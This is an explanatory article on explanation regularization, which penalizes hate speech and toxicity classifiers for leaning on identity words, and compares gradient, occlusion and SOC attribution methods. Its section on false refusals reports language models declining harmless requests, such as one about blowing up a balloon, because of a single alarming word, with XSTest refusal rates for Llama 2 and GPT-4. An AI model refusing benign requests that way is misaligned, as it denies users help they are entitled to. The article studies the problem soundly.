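# Penalizing a model's reliance on identity words and trigger words: explanation regularization, from hate speech classifiers to false refusals

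## Why classifiers react to single words, and what explanation regularization tries to change

Explanation regularization is a way of training machine learning models that penalizes a model for relying too much on chosen parts of its input, such as particular words, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong answers. In 2019 and 2020, researchers at Google and the University of Southern California applied it to programs that detect toxic comments and hate speech, because those programs often flagged harmless sentences that merely named a social group. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, similarly sometimes refuse a safe request because it contains one alarming word.

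### What the classifiers do and how they fail

A text classifier scores how likely a piece of text is to belong to some category. For a toxicity classifier, the category is toxic comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) define these in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* as comments rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Hate speech is a narrower category because it attacks or discriminates against people as members of a group, whereas a toxic comment may simply insult one person. Whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold, and a website might delete all comments that score above it or send them to a human moderator.

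The classifier learns to score text from examples that people have labelled. Dixon and colleagues, who worked at Google's Jigsaw unit, trained theirs on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Jigsaw also runs Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, describe it as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in several fields of research. The service's last day will be December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

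A hate speech classifier can miss a hateful text (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) give an example of a false positive in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They further trained BERT, a language model from Google, to recognize hate speech. The resulting classifier flagged a post on the social network Gab claiming that black people would always be the most backward race in the world. It also flagged this sentence from the New York Times: "for many Africans, the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black". Both texts discuss race and use the word "black", but only the Gab post expresses contempt.

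Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 New York Times articles that contained group names and assumed that none contained hate speech, except in quotations. A BERT classifier trained on Gab posts wrongly flagged an average of about 22% of the articles as hate speech over ten training runs.

A classifier's error sometimes comes from a single word. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained an ordinary toxicity classifier on the Wikipedia comments. It gave "I am straight" a toxicity probability of 0.085 and "I am gay" a probability of 0.915. Words that name a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "black", are identity terms. Here "gay" is also a trigger word, meaning one whose presence pushes a model towards a decision whatever the sentence means.

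The harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes every comment above a threshold, Dixon and colleagues point out, its users will find it harder to discuss any topic where the word "gay" naturally comes up. If it uses the scores only to decide which comments moderators read first, the same bias could get comments containing the word published sooner and everyone else's later.

Commercial products have the problem too. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five moderation services, two from Google (including Perspective) and one each from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The services frequently relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged replies that argued against hate speech and slurs that members of a group had reclaimed, but let through hateful messages in coded language. Reliance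 on words can produce both errors, since a hateful message that avoids the expected words gives the classifier little to react to.

### How a word becomes tied to a label

Classifiers learn to treat "gay" as an insult because of how researchers gather training examples. The problem starts with the rarity of abuse. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. A random sample of 10,000 tweets would then contain 10 to 300 abusive ones, which gives a classifier very little to learn from, even though researchers would have to pay people to label all 10,000.

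So researchers seek out posts that are more likely to be abusive. Some search for keywords that tend to accompany abuse. Others go to websites known for it, such as Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, or Gab, which is popular with the far right. *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2022) describes 27,665 Gab posts, each labelled by at least three people. The training portion that Kennedy, Jin and colleagues used for their classifier had 24,353 posts, of which 2,027, or about one in twelve, were hateful. That is a far higher share than on Twitter, but still a small minority.

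Collecting text this way makes identity words appear more often in abusive sentences. People on a white supremacist forum mention Jews and Muslims mostly to attack them, and a keyword search for abuse returns similar sentences. In one dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" occurred in abusive posts. The association is weaker in the Wikipedia comments, where Dixon and colleagues found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. Since roughly one comment in ten was toxic, this implies that more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic.

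The skew varies by word and by source. On Wikipedia, "black" was hardly more frequent in toxic comments (0.7%) than in comments overall (0.6%), and "atheist" was slightly less frequent. On Gab, "black" was among the words that a simple classifier weighted most heavily as signs of hate. The same word can therefore trigger a classifier trained on one website but not one trained on another.

The last step happens in training, which shows the model labelled examples and adjusts it wherever its answers are wrong. If most sentences with "gay" are labelled "toxic", a model that raises its score whenever the word appears will be right about most of them. To do better, it would have to distinguish an insult from a plain statement, and it can learn that only from examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Dixon and colleagues blame the shortage of such examples. Their type of model could use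 context, but with too little data it had "no error signal" requiring it to.

A common correction for rare labels may strengthen a classifier's reliance on single words. Hateful posts were rare in the Gab data, so Kennedy and colleagues made each one count ten times as much as a harmless post during training. This keeps a model from scoring well by calling everything harmless. But it also penalizes a missed hateful post much more than a false alarm, so reacting to a word can reduce the total penalty even when most of its uses are innocent.

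Identity terms are the most damaging example of a general problem. One widely used Twitter dataset contained many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on it and tested it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them as abusive, although a manual check found that at most 5% were. "Football" had become a trigger word because of how the dataset's tweets had been chosen.

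Researchers can easily overlook this because they usually test a classifier on examples set aside from the same collection. The test posts then have the same skew as the training posts, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut still scores well. On its own dataset, the football classifier reached an F1 of 80.5 out of 100. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are abusive with the share of abusive posts that the classifier catches. On five other datasets, the same type of classifier, trained on the same tweets, scored between 53 and 62.

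### Why deleting the words is not enough

The simplest remedy is to remove identity terms from the text before the classifier processes it, but this can also remove what makes a post abusive. Wiegand and colleagues quote a post that reads "Jews don't marry children. Muslims do. All the time." It contains no slur or swear word. Its hostility lies entirely in what it claims about a named group, so removing the two group names leaves no accusation for a classifier to detect.

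Kennedy and colleagues measured the trade-off with a simple model that counts words and ignores their order. When they removed 25 group words from the Gab posts, the share of New York Times articles that the model correctly classified as not hateful rose from 75.6% to 89.7%, but its F1 for detecting hate speech on Gab fell from 59.6 to 53.4. Liu and Avci instead replaced every identity term in the Wikipedia comments with the same neutral placeholder, and F1 fell from 72.8 to 60.7.

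These drops probably overstate the damage somewhat. The test posts came from the same skewed sources as the training posts, so the shortcut may have produced part of the score that was lost. But the post about Muslims shows that some of the loss is real.

Another remedy is to rebalance the training data. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them harmless, so that the identity terms most skewed toward toxic examples would appear in enough harmless ones. This reduced the bias without hurting the classifier's general performance. The method works well when suitable text is free and plentiful, as it was for them. Liu and Avci object that collecting more data is often expensive, and wanted to correct the model directly.

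### Being right for the right reasons

The direct correction starts from a distinction in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). A model is accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but it is right for the right reasons only if the rules behind those predictions also work in new situations and agree with what experts know about the subject.

They illustrate the difference with a medical model, built by other researchers, for identifying which pneumonia patients needed care most urgently. The model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk of returning to hospital. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals had given those patients better care from the start. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but measuring the model's accuracy on past records would not have exposed the error. A hospital that followed the model might have withheld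 the care that had produced the good outcomes.

Ross and colleagues proposed having a person mark the parts of the input that should not affect the model's output. Training then measures how strongly the output depends on those parts and adds a penalty that grows with the dependence. The model is still trained to answer correctly, so it has to rely on other parts of the input.

One of their experiments used images of handwritten digits. Each training image had a small gray square in a corner, and the square's shade indicated the digit. In the test images the shade was random. An ordinary network learned to rely on the square, so it classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When the researchers penalized dependence on the squares, the network learned to recognize the digits instead. A hate speech classifier can rely on identity terms in the same way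 that the ordinary network relied on the square.

Unlike a gray square, which never has any bearing on which digit someone wrote, the word "Muslim" does bear on whether a sentence attacks Muslims. It therefore matters that the penalty is soft, so the model can still use a marked word where that improves its answers enough to outweigh the penalty. Ross and colleagues chose to discourage the use of misleading features rather than remove them from the input, partly because the people who mark features as irrelevant can be wrong.

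Liu and Avci applied the idea to toxicity classifiers, and Kennedy and colleagues applied it to hate speech classifiers. Both groups listed identity terms and penalized the model whenever one of them contributed to a decision, aiming for a contribution of zero. Kennedy and colleagues wanted "black" to count for nothing by itself, but still wanted the combination of "black" and a hateful context to be able to affect the decision. Whether a penalty can separate the two depends on how researchers measure a word's contribution and whether that measurement reflects what the model does. If it doesn't, training may change the measurement without changing the model's behaviour.

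### From flagged comments to refused requests

Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, but the models then decline some harmless ones too, which is called false refusal or over-refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on a mixture of ordinary instructions and harmful requests with model refusals. The trained model correctly refused to answer "How do I blow up a house?", but it also refused "How do I blow up a balloon?". It apologized, said it could not help with anything potentially harmful, and added a reminder to be careful when handling balloons.

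Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built *XSTEST*, a test for this fault, from 250 safe questions that contain dangerous-sounding words and 200 similar questions that are unsafe. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%. Those models are now old, but Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) report in *Which Words a Model Fears* that a single word can still make much newer models refuse a benign request.

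Röttger and colleagues suspect the same cause as in hate speech classifiers. If "killing" appeared almost only in dangerous requests during safety training, a model could learn to refuse because of that word and ignore the rest of the sentence. They could not check this because Meta had not published the training data. This association is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the system prompt had a large effect too. When they removed it and left the model unchanged, Llama 2's full refusals of safe questions fell from 38% to 14%.

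Röttger and colleagues mention regularization as a possible remedy, citing Kennedy and colleagues, but they did not try it. A penalty on trigger words might reduce false refusals in the way that a penalty on identity terms was meant to reduce false positives, but there are two obvious difficulties. First, a classifier returns one score, and the penalty can act on whatever a word adds to it, whereas a chatbot writes a reply, so someone must first decide how to measure refusal as a number. Second, "gay" by itself is no evidence of toxicity, but "blow up" is some evidence of a dangerous request, and a model that gave it no weight might answer questions it ought to refuse. A useful penalty would have to weaken the effect of "blow up" by itself while still letting the model refuse a request to blow up a house.

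## Measuring how much one word contributes to a decision

To penalize a word's contribution, researchers must first express it as a number, called an attribution. Different methods of computing attributions can disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) applied four common methods to the same BERT classifier and film review. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle.

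An attribution that goes into a training loss also has to vary smoothly with the model's weights, because training works out how a small change in each weight would change the loss. It has to take little compute as well, because training recomputes it every time a listed word comes up.

### An invented scorer

The following hate speech scorer is invented, but it is simple enough to compare the measures by hand. It gives each sentence the score

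s = 2.0 (if it has a group word) + 1.5 (if it has an insult) + 1.0 (if it has both) − 1.5

and flags the sentence if s is above zero.

| The sentence contains | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −1.5 | no |
| an insult only | 0.0 | no |
| a group word only | 0.5 | yes, wrongly |
| both | 3.0 | yes |

The 2.0 causes the false positive, so a good penalty would shrink it but keep the 1.0 for the combination. Real classifiers usually convert the raw score s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rises steeply around s = 0 and flattens as it approaches 0 or 1.

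### Gradients

The input gradient is the derivative ∂f/∂x, where f is the model's output and x is the number that represents the word. It measures how steeply the output changes for a small change in x. In the invented scorer, x is 1 if the group word is present and 0 if it is absent. The gradient of s is 2.0 in a neutral sentence and 3.0 in an insulting one, because the scorer adds an extra 1.0 when the group word and an insult appear together.

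A single backward pass, which training uses anyway, computes the gradients for all the words. Ross and colleagues chose input gradients partly for their speed. A popular alternative, LIME, makes many altered copies of each input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Using gradients also avoids having to choose how to alter the text.

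The weakness of gradients is that they describe the model only very close to the current input. In the invented scorer, removing the group word lowers the probability of hate speech by 0.44 in the neutral sentence and by 0.45 in the insulting one. But the gradient of the probability is 0.47 in the neutral sentence and only 0.14 in the insulting one, because the probability curve is flatter there. A penalty on this gradient would hardly reduce the model's reliance on the word in sentences where the model is already confident. Ross and colleagues got their best results by penalizing the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities of the possible answers. This gradient does not vanish when the model is confident.

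Input times gradient, x × ∂f/∂x, estimates how far the output would fall if x shrank to zero, assuming the output changes at a constant rate along the way. It takes the same computation as the gradient alone and fails in the same flat regions, where that assumption is wrong.

Integrated gradients do not need the assumption. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline x′, an input that carries no information, and move in a straight line to the real input x, adding up the gradients along the way:

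IG = (x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x dt

Here t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. If there are several inputs, they all move together, and each one's attribution uses the derivative with respect to that input.

One of their examples is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. Along that path the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in output.

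Integrated gradients are also complete, meaning the attributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline. For the invented scorer's insulting sentence about a group, with an empty sentence as the baseline, the group word gets 2.5 and the insult gets 2.0. These add up to 4.5, the difference between the baseline score of −1.5 and the sentence's score of 3.0. Each word's attribution includes half of the extra 1.0 that the scorer adds when both words appear.

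Several proofs show that integrated gradients is the only method with a certain set of desirable properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, however, that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The user must also choose a baseline. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting all the numbers that represent the words to zero. This baseline doesn't correspond to any actual sentence, but it worked well for them.

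The other drawback is computing time. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by averaging over points on the path, and Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points. Liu and Avci's toxicity classifier took 1 minute to train without the penalty, 6 minutes with a penalty that used 10 points, and 30 minutes with one that used 50. Part of the extra time comes from penalizing a gradient at all, because training then has to take the derivative of a derivative.

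### Turning a word's many gradients into one number

A real model represents each word with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. Liu and Avci's classifier used 128 numbers per word, so each word had 128 gradients. The individual numbers have no readable meaning, as *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) notes, so researchers combine their gradients into one score per word.

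Two common ways to combine the gradients for a word's embedding into one score are to take their mean or their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, with gradients of 0.6 and −0.8. The mean is −0.1 and the L2 norm is 1.0. The mean is close to zero because the positive and negative gradients nearly cancel, even though the output is sensitive to both numbers.

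The mean gradient reflects how the output would change if every number in the word's embedding rose by the same small amount. This shift is arbitrary and need not bring the word closer to any other word. The L2 norm is the steepest change in the output that any small shift of the embedding could cause. It has no sign, so it cannot separate a word that raises the toxicity score from one that lowers it, but this matters little for a penalty that aims for zero. The mean has a more serious problem, because positive and negative gradients can cancel. A model could bring the mean to zero and still be sensitive to the word, whereas the L2 norm is zero only if every gradient is.

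Adding up signed numbers makes more sense for input times gradient and for integrated gradients, because each term already estimates a contribution to the output and the sum estimates the contribution of the whole word. Liu and Avci summed their integrated gradients this way. A "mean" can also be an average of absolute values, which don't cancel. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) averages gradients like this.

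Bastings and colleagues tested these choices on classifiers trained to rely on planted words. They took three datasets, including one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and added examples to each in which made-up words determined the label. Classifiers trained on the altered data correctly labelled almost every new sentence containing a planted word, while those trained on the original data did no better than chance on the same sentences. The first group's decisions therefore had to depend on the planted words, so a good measure should give those words the highest scores.

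How well a measure works seems to depend on the type of model. In a toxicity test with a single planted word, the L2 norm of BERT's gradients ranked that word first 99% of the time. The mean gradient did so 41% to 44% of the time, and input times gradient 41%. Integrated gradients ranged from 16% to 69%, depending on the baseline and on whether the researchers used raw scores or probabilities. On an LSTM, an older type of network, input times gradient found the word every time, and the L2 norm only 37% of the time.

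### Masking the word

Occlusion replaces the word with a neutral placeholder and measures how far the score falls:

occlusion(w) = s(x) − s(x with w masked)

Occlusion requires one extra run of the model for each word of interest. It compares two actual outputs, so it does not depend on the slope at one point. In the invented scorer, occlusion gives the group word a contribution of 2.0 in the neutral sentence and 3.0 in the insulting one.

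A sentence with a masked word may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may change for that reason alone. A word's occlusion score also depends on the rest of the sentence. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, give the example of a film review containing "not interesting". Removing "interesting" makes the review less negative, so occlusion scores "interesting" as a negative word, although the score reflects the effect of the whole phrase.

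They proposed sampling and occlusion (SOC) to separate a word from its neighbours. SOC keeps the word but removes a number of words around it, and a language model fills the gap with other plausible words. The method then applies occlusion to the new sentence, repeats this with other fillings and averages the results:

SOC(w) = average over sampled contexts c of [s(x with c) − s(x with c and w masked)]

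Suppose one in ten sampled contexts contains an insult. For the invented scorer, SOC then gives the group word a contribution of 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 2.1. The result is the same whether the original sentence was neutral or insulting, as long as SOC replaced the insult.

| Attribution of the group word | Neutral sentence | Insulting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient of s | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.0 | 2.5 |
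| Occlusion | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| SOC | 2.1 | 2.1 |

This difference matters for a penalty. Let a be the weight of the group word by itself, which starts at 2.0, and c the weight of the combination, which starts at 1.0. Occlusion equals a in neutral sentences and a + c in insulting ones, so a penalty can bring both to zero only by making a and c zero. The scorer would then give an insult aimed at a group a score of 0.0, the same as any other insult, and would not flag it. Integrated gradients have the same problem, since they equal a in neutral sentences and a + 0.5c in insulting ones.

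SOC equals a + 0.1c in both sentences, so it reaches zero if a falls to −0.1 while c stays at 1.0. The neutral sentence then scores −1.6, which removes the false positive, and the insulting one scores 0.9, so the scorer still flags it as hateful.

Training would still weaken the combination a little. A penalty on the square of a + 0.1c pushes on c a tenth as hard as on a, whereas in an insulting sentence a penalty on squared occlusion pushes on both equally. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this property of SOC may explain why it preserved more of their classifier's ability to detect hate speech than word removal did.

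How well the combination survives the penalty depends on the sampled contexts. Jin and colleagues trained their language model on the same data as the classifier, and a language model trained on Gab posts would probably put insults next to the word "Jew" more than a tenth of the time. If half the contexts contained an insult, the penalty would push on c half as hard as on a. Sampling also leaves insults outside the replaced stretch of text unchanged.

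To analyse finished classifiers, Kennedy and colleagues drew 20 samples and used a context window of 20 words, but during training they reduced both to 5. Such small samples are noisy. If one context in ten contains an insult, 59% of five-context samples will contain none.

Some evidence suggests that sampling helps. Jin and colleagues compared attributions with the weights of a simple model that counts words. If that model is accurate, its weights indicate how important each word is in general. For BERT on film reviews, the correlation was 0.22 for occlusion and 0.63 for SOC.

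SOC takes longer than occlusion, but it is practical for a model of BERT's size. One pass through the Gab training data took Kennedy and colleagues about 5 minutes without a penalty, 12.6 minutes with occlusion and 19.6 minutes with SOC. Memory use rose by only 7% with SOC. Neither method requires computing second derivatives.

### Attention weights

BERT and most modern language models also compute attention weights, which some researchers use as attributions. At each layer, the model updates the representation at every word position by mixing in information from other positions. The weight that position i gives to position j is

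a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σₘ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d)

where q and k are vectors that the model computes for each position and d is their length. The weights for each i add up to 1. A classifier like BERT usually bases its decision on one special position, so the weight from there to "gay" can serve as a score for "gay". Since a model has many layers with several sets of weights each, researchers have to average or combine them.

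Attention weights need almost no extra computation, but they measure how much information is drawn from each position, not how that information affects the decision. A word with a large weight might raise the toxicity score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that attention gives an incomplete picture because information can also reach the output by other routes.

### Which measures detect biased decisions

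Planting a word makes for an artificial test, so it is also useful to look at real comments. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) examined whether attributions can be used to find biased decisions about such comments. From two datasets of online comments with toxicity labels, Civil Comments and Jigsaw, they selected comments that mention a race (black or white), a gender (female or male) or a religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity.

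The researchers tested five models. BERT and the similar RoBERTa were trained as classifiers. For the small chat models Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, they simply asked the model whether a comment was toxic. Other methods of reducing bias had already been applied to some versions of each model.

For each decision, Wang and colleagues computed two numbers. The model's reliance on identity terms was the largest attribution, ignoring sign, among the identity terms in the comment. Its unfairness was the change in its answer when they swapped the group for another:

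unfairness = |p(original comment) − average p(comment with another group)|

where p is the probability of the label that the model had chosen. They then calculated the correlation between reliance and unfairness. A high correlation means that someone who sees only the attributions can tell which decisions would have changed with the group.

They compared 16 variants of attribution methods, though not SOC. The table gives their results on the measures defined above for comments about race in Civil Comments. The times are for computing the attributions of one comment.

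| Measure | Correlation, BERT | Correlation, Qwen3-4B | Seconds, BERT | Seconds, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring sign | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 4.20 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 4.20 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.78 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
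| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 1.78 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

Occlusion did best on BERT, and the L2-based measures did best on Qwen3-4B. Means did worse than L2 norms in every pairing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to signs, since a mean is useful only if the method gets the direction of each contribution right. The BERT results also fit the geometrical explanation, because the mean of the plain gradients, which is arbitrary, was useless, while the mean of the integrated gradients, which is proportional to an estimated contribution, did fairly well. The general pattern held for the other models and for Jigsaw, and a smaller test on the sentiment of 1,000 tweets gave similar results.

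The correlations are much lower for the chat model. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. Chatbots that refuse safe requests resemble Qwen3-4B more than BERT, so these lower figures better indicate how well attributions would work on refusals.

Even a perfect attribution would not produce a correlation of 1, because relying on a word is different from treating groups unfairly. If "black" and "white" each added 2.0 to a score, the model would rely heavily on both words, but swapping them would not change the score. The swap test therefore misses a model that raises the score equally for every group, even though such a model would still flag harmless comments.

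In a small study, Wang and colleagues showed people attributions for 48 decisions and asked them to rate how biased each decision was. The ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 for occlusion without signs, 0.34 for occlusion with signs, and 0.12 for the L2 version of input times gradient, although people found that last measure the easiest to interpret. The researchers also used several of the measures in a training penalty. This is a separate test because a measure that detects a bias may not remove it well.

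### Asking a language model to judge instead

Wang and colleagues also tried asking a language model whether a decision was biased, which doesn't require access to the internals of the model that made the decision. They used 4,000 decisions that Qwen3-4B had made about comments mentioning race, and two judges: Qwen3-4B itself and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. In one version, they asked the judge whether stereotypes had influenced the decision. In another, they asked it to list the five words that had influenced the decision most, and counted the decision as biased if the list included an identity term. For comparison, they flagged the half of the decisions with the highest L2 gradient scores.

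| Method | Decisions flagged | Mean unfairness, flagged | Mean unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
| Gradient, L2 | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B flagged few decisions, and those were less biased than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better, but the decisions it didn't flag were still nearly as biased as the average. The gradient separated more biased decisions from less biased ones far more sharply.

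Some of the gradient's advantage may come from the model's confidence. When a model is almost certain, swapping the group barely changes the probability, and the gradient of the probability is tiny for every word. Both judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a stronger judge might narrow the gap. But a judge given only the comment and the decision still has to infer which words mattered, whereas a gradient comes from the computation that produced the decision.

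## Choosing which words to penalize

A penalty acts directly only on the words it covers, so someone has to list the words to penalize. The model can keep relying on a word that causes false positives if the list omits it. Penalizing a word that is good evidence of abuse makes the model worse at finding abuse.

### Drawing up the list

Kennedy and colleagues took their words from the training data. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word one weight, on the Gab posts and picked 25 group identifiers from the words with the heaviest weights for hate. Most refer to people by religion, race, gender or sexual orientation, such as "muslim", "blacks" and "lesbian", but the list also includes "allah", "religion" and "race". For Stormfront, they kept the 10 words that also ranked high in a model trained on that forum's posts. "White" was not among them, presumably because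 people on a white supremacist forum use it in harmless and hateful posts alike.

This method finds words that a classifier is likely to misuse on a particular dataset. But the words that a simple model weights most heavily may not be the ones that BERT relies on most, and the method will miss words for groups that the training posts rarely mention.

Liu and Avci wrote their list by hand, which lets the author include groups regardless of what the data contain. But some of the words may not need a penalty. In their ordinary classifier, "gay" had an average attribution of 0.272, "homosexual" 0.085, "teenage" 0.030 and "lesbian" only 0.012. Liu and Avci compare their approach to a blacklist, which has the same weaknesses, and suggest that future work extract the problem words automatically.

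Word lists differ a great deal. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) prints several of them. Dixon and colleagues' list of 50 terms includes "canadian", "elderly" and "deaf", and shares only nine terms with Kennedy and colleagues' list of 25. A list of 12 words for testing misogyny classifiers, including "wife", "girl" and "she", shares only "woman" and "women" with Kennedy and colleagues' list.

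Researchers usually leave slurs off the list of penalized words. Wang and colleagues excluded them because they considered slurs fair evidence of abuse. Kennedy and colleagues' list also has none, although the N-word had the highest average SOC score of any word in their BERT classifier. As a result, the penalty does not stop the model from flagging harmless uses of a slur, such as quoting or reclaiming it.

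### What a longer list costs

Kennedy and colleagues also tested how the number of words removed affects their word-counting model's performance. They removed random subsets of their 25 words, from none to all, and repeated this five times for each subset size. As they removed more words, the model wrongly flagged fewer New York Times articles but got worse at detecting hate speech on Gab. Averaged over all 25 words, removing one word cut the share of articles wrongly flagged by 0.56 percentage points and lowered F1 by 0.25 points.

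A longer list is therefore not necessarily better. The averages probably hide large differences between words, because the subsets were random and "jews" and "religion" were equally likely to be included. Adding words one at a time, starting with those that cause the most false positives, would be more informative. The experiment also can't show what happens with other groups, since the researchers chose articles that contained the listed words. Even so, the model flagged about one article in ten after all 25 words were removed, so other words must also have been triggering it.

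Penalizing a word should do less harm than removing it, since BERT can still use a penalized word in combination with its context. A penalty also has little effect on words the model hardly uses. If it grows with the square of the attribution, as Liu and Avci's does, an attribution of 0.272 is penalized about 500 times as heavily as one of 0.012. Adding "lesbian" to their list would then have done almost no harm, whereas deleting the word from every comment would have removed information.

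### Meanings, spellings and word pieces

Some listed words have several meanings. "Race" can be a contest, "brown" a surname and "white" part of "White House". Penalizing these uses does little harm, because they should not count as evidence of hate. Penalizing an identity term is more of a problem when someone uses it as an insult. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their penalty teaches the classifier to disregard the term in those cases too.

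*Explain the Flag* (2026) reports the opposite error in a system that combines a language model with vocabularies of potentially harmful terms in English, French and Greek. With the first version of the instructions, the model tended to flag every occurrence of a term, even where it meant something else. Asking the model to work out the meaning first seemed to help. A training penalty could use the same step to skip occurrences where an identity term is an insult, but this would add another model whose mistakes affect the training.

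Spelling matters because a program usually looks for exact matches. Kennedy and colleagues' list has "muslim" and "muslims" but not "moslems". In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) asked people to mark the words that made Twitter and Gab posts hateful or offensive. "Moslems" was among the three content words marked most often in hateful posts. The unusual spelling may itself signal hostility, so the word may not belong on the list. Other gaps look accidental. The list has "africans" but not "african", and "mexican" but not "mexicans".

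The list also has "democat", presumably a misspelling of "democrat". Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) repeated the experiments with the same words and reprinted that spelling in *Reproducibility Report*. If the programs also used it, the penalty never applied to "democrat".

BERT splits words that are not in its vocabulary into pieces, so a program that applies the penalty has to find all the pieces of a listed word and combine or mask them. The model's reaction to one word may also spread to other words that share a piece with it. Before Kennedy and colleagues added their penalty, "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous" were among the 20 words with the highest average SOC scores, probably because they start with the same two letters as the N-word and BERT may split them all after "ni".

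None of those three words was on the list, yet each fell by more than 500 places in the ranking after training with the penalty. So did "muhammad", while "mosques" fell by 260. This suggests that a penalty can also affect words related to the listed ones. But rankings of rare words are noisy ("stayed" rose by more than 5,600 places), so relying on this effect to fill gaps in a list would be unwise.

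### Missing groups and other languages

Attanasio and colleagues tested what happens when a word list omits the group being targeted. They trained BERT to detect misogyny in 4,000 English tweets, using Kennedy and colleagues' SOC penalty and word list. Then they took "woman" and "women" off the list and trained it again.

They measured bias on artificial sentences such as "I hate all women" and "I love all women", half of them hateful. For the sentences with each identity term, they calculated the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one (50% is chance). They then averaged the AUCs across terms.

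| Training | AUC on artificial sentences | F1 for misogyny on real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| SOC penalty, full list | 78.1 | 60.5 |
| SOC penalty without "woman" and "women" | 68.6 | 43.7 |

Attanasio and colleagues conclude that dependence on a list is a serious weakness. The lower AUC fits this, but the fall in F1 is harder to explain. Without the two words, the list was mostly words like "muslim" and "mexican", which are probably rare in tweets about women. Penalizing rare words should have little effect, but the classifier became much worse than it was with no penalty. Unstable training may be part of the reason, since the results with the SOC penalty varied a lot between training runs.

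A list that covered every group would be very long. The English list of target groups in *HateXScore* (2026), a set of measures for judging explanations of hate speech, names countries from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe and includes terms such as "refugee", "stateless" and "intersex", but it doesn't give the plural or slang name for each group.

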